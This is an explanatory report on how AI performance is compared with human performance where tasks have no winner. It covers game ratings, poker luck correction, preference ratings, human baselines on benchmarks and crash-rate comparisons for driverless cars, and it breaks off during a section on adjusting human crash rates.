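# Comparing AI and human performance on tasks without a win or a loss

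## What is lost when a task has no winner?

Researchers compare AI with people to find out which human tasks machines can do, how well, and how quickly that is changing. In chess or Go, the comparison is easy to set up because the machine can play a person and researchers can count the wins. Driving, writing and most paid work are graded tasks, meaning that their results are better or worse by degrees and no rule declares a winner. To compare a driverless car with human drivers, or a language model with novelists, researchers have to measure something other than wins, such as crashes per million miles, readers' preferences, an expert's marks or the time a job takes. Each of these measures lacks something that a game provides.

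### What games provide

Programmers have written game-playing software since the earliest days of AI. Anthony Cohn's *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* gives several reasons. People take good chess as a sign of intelligence, games call for planning and reasoning under uncertainty, and a game is usually a closed world, in which a short tutorial can describe every object and legal move. Two matches became landmarks. In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and in 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a top-grade professional, four games to one.

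Nobody had to argue afterwards about who had won. Games of this kind meet four conditions:

- There is an agreed outcome. The rules define checkmate, and both sides accept the rules before they start.
- Both sides play under the same conditions, with the same board and the same legal moves.
- Repetition is cheap. The players can set up the pieces again and play another game, so one lucky result need not settle anything.
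- There is a ladder of rated human opponents, from beginners to champions, and a program's results against some of them show where it stands among all of them.

The ladder depends on the Elo rating, a number computed from wins, draws and losses that predicts how often one player will beat another. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed it for the United States Chess Federation, which adopted it in 1960. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

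E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. Take a player rated 1800 who meets a player rated 1600. The exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 76 points. After each game both ratings move in proportion to the surprise: the new rating is the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the federation chooses. With K at 32, the player on 1800 gains about 8 points for beating the player on 1600 and drops about 24 for losing. A rating that starts out wrong therefore drifts towards the right value as the games add up.

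A single match is weaker evidence than a rating. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a page by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that Deep Blue's victory did not show that it was the stronger player overall. The page dates AI's overtaking of the best human players to 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association gave the program Rybka 1.2 a rating of 2902, against 2851 for Kasparov, then the highest-rated human. This comparison is slightly imprecise, because Elo ratings are valid only within the pool of players who produced them, and these two come from different lists. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558, so far above the highest rating any person has reached, 2882, that the imprecision no longer mattered.

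In Go, a program's strength against a human can be inferred from its games against another program. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017, but over only three games. That October, a newer version beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. The Elo formula gives the same threshold, because under it the odds multiply along a chain of players. Odds of 89 to 11 for the October version over the May version, times odds of 11 to 89 for the May version over Ke Jie, give even odds. It is therefore fairly clear how the newer program compares with the best human, although this evidence includes no games between them.

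### Poker, where the winner may be lucky

Poker has an agreed outcome, since anyone can count the chips, but luck in the deal can hide which player is better. In 2015 a program called Claudico played 80,000 hands of no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals and lost by more than 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand). According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), even a loss of that size over that many hands was on the very edge of statistical significance and not conclusive.

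Claudico's successor, Libratus, played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days in January 2017. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, a margin that its developers called statistically significant in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. The professionals played from morning to evening for a prize pool of $200,000, which *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) cites as an example of what it takes to demonstrate superhuman play. Statistical uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of hands, so detecting an edge half as large requires four times as many hands.

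*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that makes poker results more precise without more hands, by subtracting luck. At each deal, and at each move by a player whose strategy the researchers know, the method compares the estimated value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened. It treats the difference as luck and subtracts it from the chips won. Since this luck averages out to zero, the corrected result is unbiased even if the value estimates are poor. The paper found that the method can cut the number of hands needed more than tenfold. In *PokerSkill* (2026), a test of language models at poker, the reduction was about thirtyfold. Its 5,000 hands gave the precision of 150,000 uncorrected hands, which would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each model configuration.

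Researchers can correct for luck more exactly in poker than in driving, because the rules of poker fix the probability of every card, while no rules fix the probability that a child runs into the road.

### Two drivers and two stories

Suppose a human and a machine each drive 10,000 miles in a year without a crash, and a person and a language model each write a 500-word story about a funeral. Neither task has a win or a loss to settle which driver or which writer was better.

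Everyone agrees that a crash is a bad outcome, but neither driver crashed. One was quicker and the other gave cyclists more room, and people disagree about how much each of those matters. The stories don't even have an outcome that everyone agrees is bad. One reader wants a plot and another wants good sentences, and no rule makes either of them wrong.

The conditions also differ. One driver may have spent the year on dry motorways and the other in city traffic in the rain. The two writers can be given the same instructions, but one takes a week and draws on funerals they have attended, while the other takes seconds and draws on an enormous body of text. It is hard to say what equal conditions would mean for the writers.

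Drivers and writers are hard to compare by repeating the task. If an ordinary driver averages one crash per million miles, that driver has a 99% chance of driving 10,000 miles in a year without one, and a driver who is twice as dangerous has a 98% chance. A year without a crash is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of driver someone is. A language model can write another hundred stories in an afternoon, but a human author cannot, and people have to read every extra story. Each new story is also a new task that may happen to suit one writer better, whereas a second game of chess has the same rules and starting position as the first.

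Without wins and losses, it is harder to rank people by skill. A driving licence shows that someone is allowed to drive, but not whether they are at the 30th or the 90th percentile of drivers. Writers have sales, prizes and reviews, but these often rank them differently.

The same video game can provide both a task with a win or a loss and a task without one. Cohn describes an annual contest in which programs play *Angry Birds*, and a companion contest in which programs design new levels for it. In the design contest, human judges decide which level is the most fun, and the organisers left "fun" undefined to avoid biasing them.

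### Disagreement, rarity and delay

Graded tasks lack a usable result for at least three different reasons, which call for different remedies.

Sometimes nobody agrees what counts as better, as with fiction or persuasion. The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* contrasts persuasion with chess, where a program that beats everyone is superhuman by any definition. To compare persuaders, researchers must first decide whether to count small changes of mind or large ones, loosely held views or firm ones, stated opinions or actions. A system could be better than any human at getting people to give $5 and worse at getting them to join a monastery. More data does not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what to measure.

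On other tasks, people agree on the outcome but it is rare, as with road deaths in driving. More data does help here, but enough is hard to collect, because comparing crash rates requires very large mileages. Researchers who cannot wait for that mileage may instead count a more frequent event, such as hard braking, and assume that it rises and falls with the rare one.

For some tasks, people agree on what a good outcome is but have to wait years to see it. A pension adviser's plan proves good or bad over decades, and a reading lesson may matter most when the child is an adult. By then, the AI system that gave the advice or taught the lesson will probably be out of use. Evaluators therefore have to rely on an early sign, such as a test score at the end of term, which may not show which effects will fade or appear only later.

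One task can have several of these problems. Driving safety is hard to measure mostly because crashes are rare, but if good driving also includes comfort and courtesy, part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as good.

### Measuring something else

A proxy metric is a countable measure that researchers use in place of the quality they care about, such as crashes per mile for good driving. To interpret the AI's result, they also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same metric. Both results are only as useful as the metric's construct validity, which is how well it captures the quality it is meant to measure. A car that drove at walking pace and stopped at every shadow might have an excellent crash record without driving well. Crashes per mile therefore has good construct validity for one part of driving but poor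 construct validity for driving as a whole. Counting more miles makes the crash rate more precise but doesn't improve its construct validity.

For stories and other matters of taste, a common substitute is the blind pairwise comparison, in which a judge sees two works, does not know who made them, and picks the better. This creates a winner where the task had none, and the mathematics of chess ratings then applies. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model in 1952. It gives each work i a positive strength p_i and sets the probability that a judge prefers work i to work j at

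P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

If each strength is written as a power of ten, p_i = 10^(R_i/400), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by p_i gives 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400)), which is the Elo formula. If judges prefer one story to another in 76% of comparisons, its rating is about 200 points higher, as it would be for a chess player who scored 76% against an opponent. With many works and many judges, a computer searches for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Not every pair has to be compared, because if two stories have each been compared with a third, their estimated strengths can be used to predict the result between them.

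The rating formula is the same, but a point on the scale no longer means the same thing. Checkmate does not depend on who is watching, but a story's rating summarises the choices of a particular panel, and another panel could reverse the ranking. An even split between two works is also ambiguous. The judges may all find the works equally good, or half may love one and half the other.

Judges' tastes can also fail to form a single scale. Suppose one reader ranks three stories A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three readers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three stories the same rating, although every reader had a firm order of preference. Cycles can also occur among game players, but the result of each game does not depend on anyone's taste.

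### How much judges agree

Before relying on a panel, researchers usually check whether its members agree with one another more than chance would produce. The usual statistic is kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa, a measure of agreement between judges, is 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.08 for general readers judging writing quality and 0.41 for readers with graduate training in writing. When judges choose between two works and pick each side about equally often, two judges choosing at random would agree half the time. A kappa of 0.08 then means that two general readers agree on 0.5 + 0.08 × 0.5, or 54%, of pairs, barely more than chance.

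A panel can have a reliable overall preference even when kappa is low. If every reader independently picks the AI's text with a probability of 60% on every pair, two readers agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Chance agreement is also 52%, so kappa is zero. Yet a few hundred such readers would favour the AI's text very reliably. Kappa measures how well one reader's choice predicts another's on a given pair, while the vote measures which way the group leans. A decisive vote with a kappa close to zero therefore describes the average of many tastes and is weak evidence for a quality that all the readers can see.

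### How long AI takes to cross the human range

These difficulties got in the way of measuring how quickly machines improve at a skill. AI Impacts' *Promising research projects* (2018) proposed taking the intellectual skills in which machines have overtaken people and finding out how long machines took to go from the worst performance to average human skill, and from average to superhuman.

The answer bears on a dispute about how quickly AI will move through the range of human ability. Some writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that this range is narrow, so an AI might go from the level of a dull person to that of Einstein very quickly. Board games suggest otherwise. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman level, and Grace estimates that Go programs took more than 30. AI Impacts (2020) also gives over 30 years for English draughts,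 and about 20 for the video game *StarCraft* from beginner to high professional level.

Most of this evidence comes from games, though. Of the five skills on AI Impacts' index page, *Range of human performance*, four are games and the fifth is diagnosing an eye disease. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* says that slow crossings of the human range may be less common outside board games. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, thought that AI was also moving gradually through the human range in translation and driving, but noted that such domains are "harder to measure". A crossing is easy to date when players are ranked, so a list of dated crossings will consist mostly of games whatever is happening in other domains.

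*AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project, applied the AI Impacts question to five skills: poker, image classification, text summarisation, static visual art and human-like dexterity. Its author soon shifted to describing mainly how AI and people differ. Some programs had played only against experts, so they could not be compared with beginners or average people, and in other tasks machines and people differed more in kind than in degree. The newest example is the image generator DALL-E, from 2021, and the verdicts describe AI at that time. The project rated AI superhuman at poker, usually superhuman at classifying images, average and unreliable at summarising, superhuman at visual art with human input, and below people at dexterity.

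The author did still date some stages, and the dates vary in what supports them.

| Task | Stage | Dates | Event that marks the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em poker | First attempt to above average | Before 1983 to 1997 | Loki, a program that played "better than average" |
| Limit hold'em poker | Above average to superhuman | 1997 to 2015 | Cepheus, a program that solved the game |
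| Visual art | First attempt to above average | Before 1973 to 2014 | The invention of generative adversarial networks |
| Visual art | Above average to superhuman | 2014 to 2021 | DALL-E |

The 2015 date for poker is firm because limit hold'em, in which the rules cap the bets, is simple enough for a computer to work out a strategy that no opponent can beat. The 1997 date is less certain because poker programs rarely faced average players, and the description of Loki's play as "better than average" was not based on a rating.

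The ImageNet contest, in which software sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, provided numerical scores for image classification at every stage. The human baseline was an error rate of 5.1%, and a Microsoft program reached 4.94% in February 2015. But people wrote the answer key, and around 6% of its labels are wrong. One reader of *AI Performance on Human Tasks* objected that a perfect score on such a test means a perfect imitation of the human labellers. A lower error rate cannot remove this doubt about the test's construct validity.

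Visual art has no correct answers to score against. The author dated above-average machine art to the invention of generative adversarial networks, which pair a program that makes images with one that tries to tell them from real ones. A portrait made with such a network sold at auction for $432,500 in 2018, and in a 2017 experiment people could not tell the output of a related system from human art. Neither result shows that a machine was better than the average artist, let alone the best. The author wrote that the comparison was difficult because no real examples existed of art made by AI alone, yet the table of stages lists AI art as becoming superhuman in 2021. The dates for art are judgement calls, and blind pairwise comparisons between DALL-E's pictures and those of artists of known standing would have supported them better, though only for the tastes of the people judging.

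## Which people should an AI be compared with?

Any claim that an AI has reached "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored 34.5%, while the exam's creators estimated that experts would score 89.8%. A model that scores 60% is far above the crowd workers but far below the estimate for experts.

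Both figures come from a collection of human scores by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group, and the collection has gaps nearly as wide on other tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student got 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%. Scores also differ between groups of experts. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, one group of people who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 81.2%. A second group, PhD-level specialists whom OpenAI recruited, scored 69.7%, so a model that scored 75% would have beaten one group and lost to the other.

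### Six groups of people

Researchers and regulators mostly choose among six groups, and each suits a different question.

| People | Question that the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| Average person | Is the AI's ability unusual in the general population? |
| Average practitioner | What would change if the AI took over the work from the people who do it now? |
| Expert | Could the AI stand in for a specialist on this task? |
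| Group of experts | Does the AI match what specialists achieve when they pool their knowledge? |
| Best performer | Has the AI gone beyond what any person can do? |
| Idealised careful practitioner | Does the AI do the job as well as someone who does it properly? |

The same system can compare well with one group of people and badly with another. For example, language models have beaten the average person on a word-association test of creativity without matching the highest-scoring people. For skilled work, beating the average person means little. Most people have never read an X-ray, so a system that reads them better than most people may still be useless to a hospital.

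A claim about the best human performer depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched for one. Chess ratings identify the players a program has to beat, but in most other fields "the best human" means the best of those who took part, and the best of ten volunteers would probably do worse than the best of ten thousand.

A group's score depends on how researchers combine its members' answers. Suppose five people each answer 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, independently of one another. A majority vote is right 84% of the time, and at least one person is right 99.8% of the time. Real people tend to miss the same questions, so the gain is usually smaller, but it can still be large. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, crowd workers averaged 77%, while a human panel reached 98% under a rule that required only two of its members to succeed.

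### How well studies describe their human participants

Naming the group is of limited use if readers cannot tell how many people took part or what they had to do. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of general-purpose AI models. Their checklist covered design, execution and reporting, and drew on the literature on measurement theory and AI evaluation. They concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to reliably measure differences between people and AI, although developers and researchers often describe models as "super-human".

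*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers questions about an image. Of these, 52 had no human baseline and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants, leaving 21 with both. Only one report stated a time limit for the people, and only one gave the resolution of their screens. The human studies may still have been careful, but readers cannot reconstruct their conditions from the reports.

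To find out whether such details matter, Kang and colleagues had 153 people answer questions about images from ten existing tests. Participants saw an image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either before or only after the image. In the main online study, people who saw the image briefly and then read the question were right 66.9% of the time, compared with 81.0% for those who read the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models that answered the same questions, 13 did better than the first group, but only 6 did better than the second.

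The drop from 13 models to 6 comes from an extreme comparison, since few people would call an 80-millisecond glimpse a fair contest. But a more ordinary choice also mattered, because reading the question first raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points among people with unlimited viewing time. Kang and colleagues recommend this condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test, but they do not treat it as the limit of human ability. On V\*, a test of small details in large images, their participants scored 60.6%, while the published human score is 98.95%. The comparison is approximate, since they used a sample of the questions and fewer answer options. A likely reason for the gap is that their participants could not zoom in.

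Better reporting would take little effort. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models in chemistry and biology, developers state how many people took part in the human baseline, what their qualifications were, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible.

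### Human groups on a scale built for AI

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. Its method assumes that performance on all the tests depends on a single general ability. It estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty from which models do well on which tests, so it can rank two models that never took the same test. But a score of 2.5, for example, is hard to interpret on its own. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to make the scores easier to interpret by entering groups of people into the data as if they were models.

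| Group | Estimated ability | Human scores behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Three tests, at least two of them taken by crowd workers |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Four tests, including the PhD student's result on MATH |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | The two GPQA groups and the estimate for MMLU |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Teams working on FrontierMath, and a rate of agreement between experts in finance |
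| Top performer | 4.53 | The olympiad medallist's result on MATH and the top player's on GeoBench |

On this scale, Claude 3 Opus scored just above the skilled generalist, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored level with the domain expert. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so the comparison no longer covers the best models. The lab extrapolated from results up to GPT-5 when it forecast that models would reach the top performer's level around October 2027.

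The lab obtained this orderly ranking only after removing 8 of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. The method estimates a test's difficulty from how poorly AI models do on it, and models have historically struggled with common-sense questions that almost anyone can answer. Most of the scores for average people came from those tests, so average people seemed to excel at very hard tasks. The experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, on which even specialists lose marks. When the lab filled in missing scores with invented but plausible ones, most expert groups moved back above the average person, who still ranked higher than the lab thought right.

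The removal is defensible for a scale of technical skill, which is how the lab presents its scale. But it means that the expected order of human groups results partly from choosing tests on which people and machines find the same things hard. A person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a question about everyday events. An AI model that can do the first may not be able to do the second, so no single number can show how it compares with people on both.

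There is also little human data behind the scale. The top is based on two people's results, and one of them, the medallist's 90%, covers all the difficulty levels of MATH, although the lab used it for the hardest level. Half of the evidence for the committee is how often finance experts agreed with one another, which doesn't measure how well a committee performs. The other half, 35% on FrontierMath, is the share of problems solved by at least one team when about 40 strong mathematicians worked in teams for four and a half hours with internet access. A reader of the lab's post objected that models cannot have passed the average human and the domain expert, since both are still employable. The lab replied that the levels describe accuracy on closed-ended questions under time limits and do not show that a model can replace an expert at work.

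### The competent and careful driver

Regulators have begun to write a comparison group for driving into law. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), a United Nations forum on vehicle rules voted on 24 June 2026 for a regulation on automated driving systems. These systems do all the driving within set conditions, with no person supervising from the driver's seat. The April 2026 draft requires them to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises documents from UNECE (the UN commission that hosts the forum), lists no change to this standard among the revisions made between April and June.

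The regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027.

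The standard describes an idealised driver but gives no method for checking whether a car matches one. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, complained to the US road safety agency that a parallel UN text with the same standard defines no baseline and no way to show equivalence. This matters especially in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the law requires standards to be stated in objective, measurable terms. Consumer Reports (2026), which usually wants stricter rules than the industry does, largely agreed. It accepted the hypothetical driver as a general concept but called it insufficient without objective criteria.

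Officials have been drafting guidance to fill this gap. A proposal of 31 May 2026, the UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), distinguished two ways of applying the standard:

- Under a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer specifies a driver, for example with a mathematical model or with data from selected human drivers, and compares the system's performance with that driver's.
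- Under a behaviour-based approach, the manufacturer sets out what competent and careful drivers do, such as slowing down in fog or anticipating that a pedestrian may step out, and shows that the system does it.

According to a summary of the later text, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers may use either approach or both, with neither presumed better. Manufacturers must explain how they determined the standard and allowed for national differences. This guidance is not final either, and UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

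Britain has leaned towards judging automated vehicles by how they drive. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on how to apply that standard, proposes ten principles, including obeying traffic law, responding to hazards early and driving predictably. The department considered a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out. Small trials would not produce enough miles to test such a target, and the government has to decide whether to allow a vehicle on the road before collision figures are available.

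A car's behaviour can be checked before it goes on sale, but someone has to judge it. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering defining a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinions of the drivers' performance. Researchers then use these opinions to derive acceptable ranges. Covering Europe's many traffic situations and driving cultures would require much larger studies.

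The British department reasons that vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers, which also raises a question of construct validity. That inference works for people partly because a person who drives well in a test also has ordinary human eyesight and common sense. A machine could show all the listed behaviours and still fail in a situation that no human driver would find difficult, so the inference needs support from crash data once the cars are in use.

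### A sober driver who is watching the road

The best-developed reference driver comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The model, called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is not drunk or drowsy and is already looking at the danger when it develops.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo uses the NIEON model. Engineers simulate conflicts that another road user starts, such as a car pulling out of a side road. They run each conflict once with Waymo's system driving and once with the NIEON model, then compare how many collisions each has and how many of those would cause injury. The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road, and it is longer when the danger becomes apparent more gradually. The engineers can make the test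 stricter or more lenient by changing how quickly the model responds.

A small change in which human is chosen for comparison can decide the result. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h (31 mph) with an obstacle 25 metres ahead, and it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to respond stops just short of the obstacle, while one who takes 1.25 seconds hits it at about 33 km/h. What it means to beat an attentive human therefore depends on the response time assumed for that human. The test also covers only how the system responds to trouble that others cause, although a careful driver gets into fewer such situations.

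Nobody can calculate how many crashes per million miles a NIEON driver has, so that rate can't be compared with the record of real driverless cars. Calculating a crash rate requires dividing by the number of miles driven, and nobody records how many miles people drive while sober, alert and looking in the right direction. The same person may be in that state at one junction and reading a message at the next. Waymo cites the missing mileage to explain why a crash-rate version of the NIEON benchmark is hard to create. Its published crash comparisons instead use all human drivers in the areas where it operates.

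Without data on how many miles people drive drunk, tired or distracted, a comparison with the average crash rate may not show whether a system is safer than careful drivers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a mile is ten times as likely to end in a crash as a mile driven carefully. If 5% of miles are driven that way, the average crash rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45 times the careful rate. A system with 20% fewer crashes than average would then crash 16% more often than careful drivers. If only 2% of miles are driven that way, the average is 1.18 times the careful rate, and the same system would crash about 6% less often than careful drivers.

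### Is the average driver a fair bar?

One argument for comparing driverless cars with the average driver is that they replace miles driven by everyone now on the road, including the drunk and the tired. A car that crashes less often than the average of all these drivers reduces crashes if it replaces a typical mixture of their miles. Waymo describes this comparison as measuring the effect on the status quo, and notes that researchers evaluated earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, in the same way. The average is also practical to calculate, because police reports provide the number of crashes and traffic counts provide the miles driven. Some respondents to the British government's call for evidence warned that a higher bar could delay driverless cars and any saving of lives.

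However, the average includes conduct that the law forbids. No examiner would pass a learner who sometimes drove drunk, even if the learner's crash rate matched the national figure. The public also seems to want driverless cars to be safer than the average driver. In a Consumer Reports survey in December 2024, 68% of American adults said that safety standards should be stricter for driverless cars than for ordinary ones, and 3% said they should be less strict. The law reform bodies of England and Wales and of Scotland consulted on three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that driverless cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

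People disagree about which drivers count as "careful and competent". The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports on six workshops with members of the public, who broadly accepted the phrase once they understood that it meant better than average. Many of the drivers thought that most people already met this standard, but many non-drivers, who often felt unsafe near traffic, disagreed. The researchers recommended explaining the phrase as the standard of the very best drivers. The department's draft principles set a lower standard, under which any human data used for comparison should represent drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Many people without exceptional skill fit that description.

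An average can also hide who gains and who loses. In the example where 5% of miles are dangerous, a careful driver who switches to a car with the average crash rate takes on 45% more risk, while someone who would have driven home drunk cuts their risk by about 85%. Whether such a car makes the roads safer depends on whose trips it replaces. The average driver is too strict a standard if the car mostly takes people home from bars, and may be too lenient if it mostly replaces professional taxi drivers. However, Waymo says there are no public data for calculating the crash rates of taxi and ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

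The choice between average and careful drivers as the benchmark matters most for systems that are only slightly better than average. Waymo reports about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than the average driver. A system with that reduction would be less safe than careful drivers only if they had such crashes at less than a fifth of the average rate.

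## How are driverless cars compared with human drivers?

Most comparisons between driverless cars and human drivers use crash rates. Researchers choose a kind of crash and calculate how many driverless cars are involved in such crashes per million miles driven. They then calculate the same rate for people driving in the same places. The crash and mileage records for the two groups follow different rules, so a careless comparison can make the same cars look much safer or much more dangerous than people.

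Nearly all the American evidence is about Waymo. The company publishes its rider-only miles, which are driven with no human driver in the car, while other operators publish few or no mileage figures. These studies compare driverless cars with the average human driver.

### Which crashes to count

In 2021 the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began requiring reports of crashes involving automated vehicles. For the first four years, companies had to report incidents that caused any damage. One report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report much less. They generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause an injury or damage above a set value, which is $1,000 in California and Texas and $300 in Arizona. Many drivers do not report even these crashes.

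*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), shows how much the comparison depends on which crashes are counted. After removing duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes on public roads, the researchers had 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between July 2021 and December 2024. That is 7.4 crashes per million miles, 83% above the human rate of 4.06. But the human rate covers only crashes reported to the police, and the researchers judged 308 of the Waymo crashes too minor for a reasonable person to have reported. The other 64 give a rate of 1.28, which is 68% below the human rate.

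Waymo's own method avoids most of this judgement by using outcomes that appear in both kinds of record:

- Any injury: someone reports an injury, whether inside the Waymo car or outside it.
- Airbag deployment: an airbag goes off in any vehicle in the crash.
- Serious injury or worse: the police report records an incapacitating or fatal injury.

An airbag count doesn't depend on whether anyone complains of pain, and a Waymo car's airbags go off even when the car is empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that towing, by contrast, is a misleading sign of a bad crash. In 791 of the federally reported crashes, only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. Damage alone would not produce this pattern, because automated cars are usually stationary when another vehicle hits them. Fleet companies also tow cars that can no longer drive themselves,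 even if the damage is slight.

Even counting injuries requires decisions. In October 2024 Waymo started to include injuries of unknown severity, which added several crashes to its total. It also added a crash in which a rider fell off a minibike and the riderless bike tumbled into a Waymo car's lane. The collision with the car did not cause the rider's injuries, but a police database would have counted them as part of the crash. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data do not count such vehicles.

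Minor crashes have since become harder to compare. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some crashes with damage of $1,000 or less, though it still requires them if only one vehicle was involved or if the automated car struck something. No records of human drivers' crashes have such a one-sided rule, and Waymo (2025) announced in its data release notes that it would stop comparing its rate of crashes involving any damage or injury with the human rate.

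### Vehicles and crashes are different units

A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is based on how many of its own vehicles crash, so the human rate has to be based on crashed vehicles as well.

Waymo gives an example of how it can mislead to compare crashes per mile for human drivers with crashed vehicles per mile for driverless cars. Two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles, but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A driverless car also drives 100 miles and then collides with a car from outside its fleet, so the fleet has one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Comparing that rate with the 0.5 makes the driverless car look twice as bad as the two people, although its record is the same as theirs.

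The mistake is easy to make because official summaries often list the number of crashes and not the number of vehicles involved. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles is therefore about 24% better than human drivers, but would appear about 32% worse if its rate were compared with the number of crashes.

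Counting injured people per mile would create a different problem, because the rate would fall as a fleet grew even if its cars were no less likely to crash. Cars in a larger fleet collide with one another more often, and each of these crashes involves two of the fleet's cars but injures the same number of people as a crash involving only one.

Rates are also easier to compare as crashes per mile than as miles per crash, because the same gain in miles per crash can mean different reductions in crashes. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes cuts the crash rate by 25%, while the same 250,000-mile gain from 250,000 to 500,000 cuts it by half.

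### How researchers adjust the human rate

Researchers estimate the human crash rate by counting the vehicles in police-reported crashes of the chosen kind in the counties where Waymo operates, then dividing by official estimates of the miles people drive there. Waymo's own researchers, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, introduced this method in *Benchmarks for retrospective automated driving system crash rate analysis*. They have since made several adjustments, most of which raise the human rate and so make Waymo look better.

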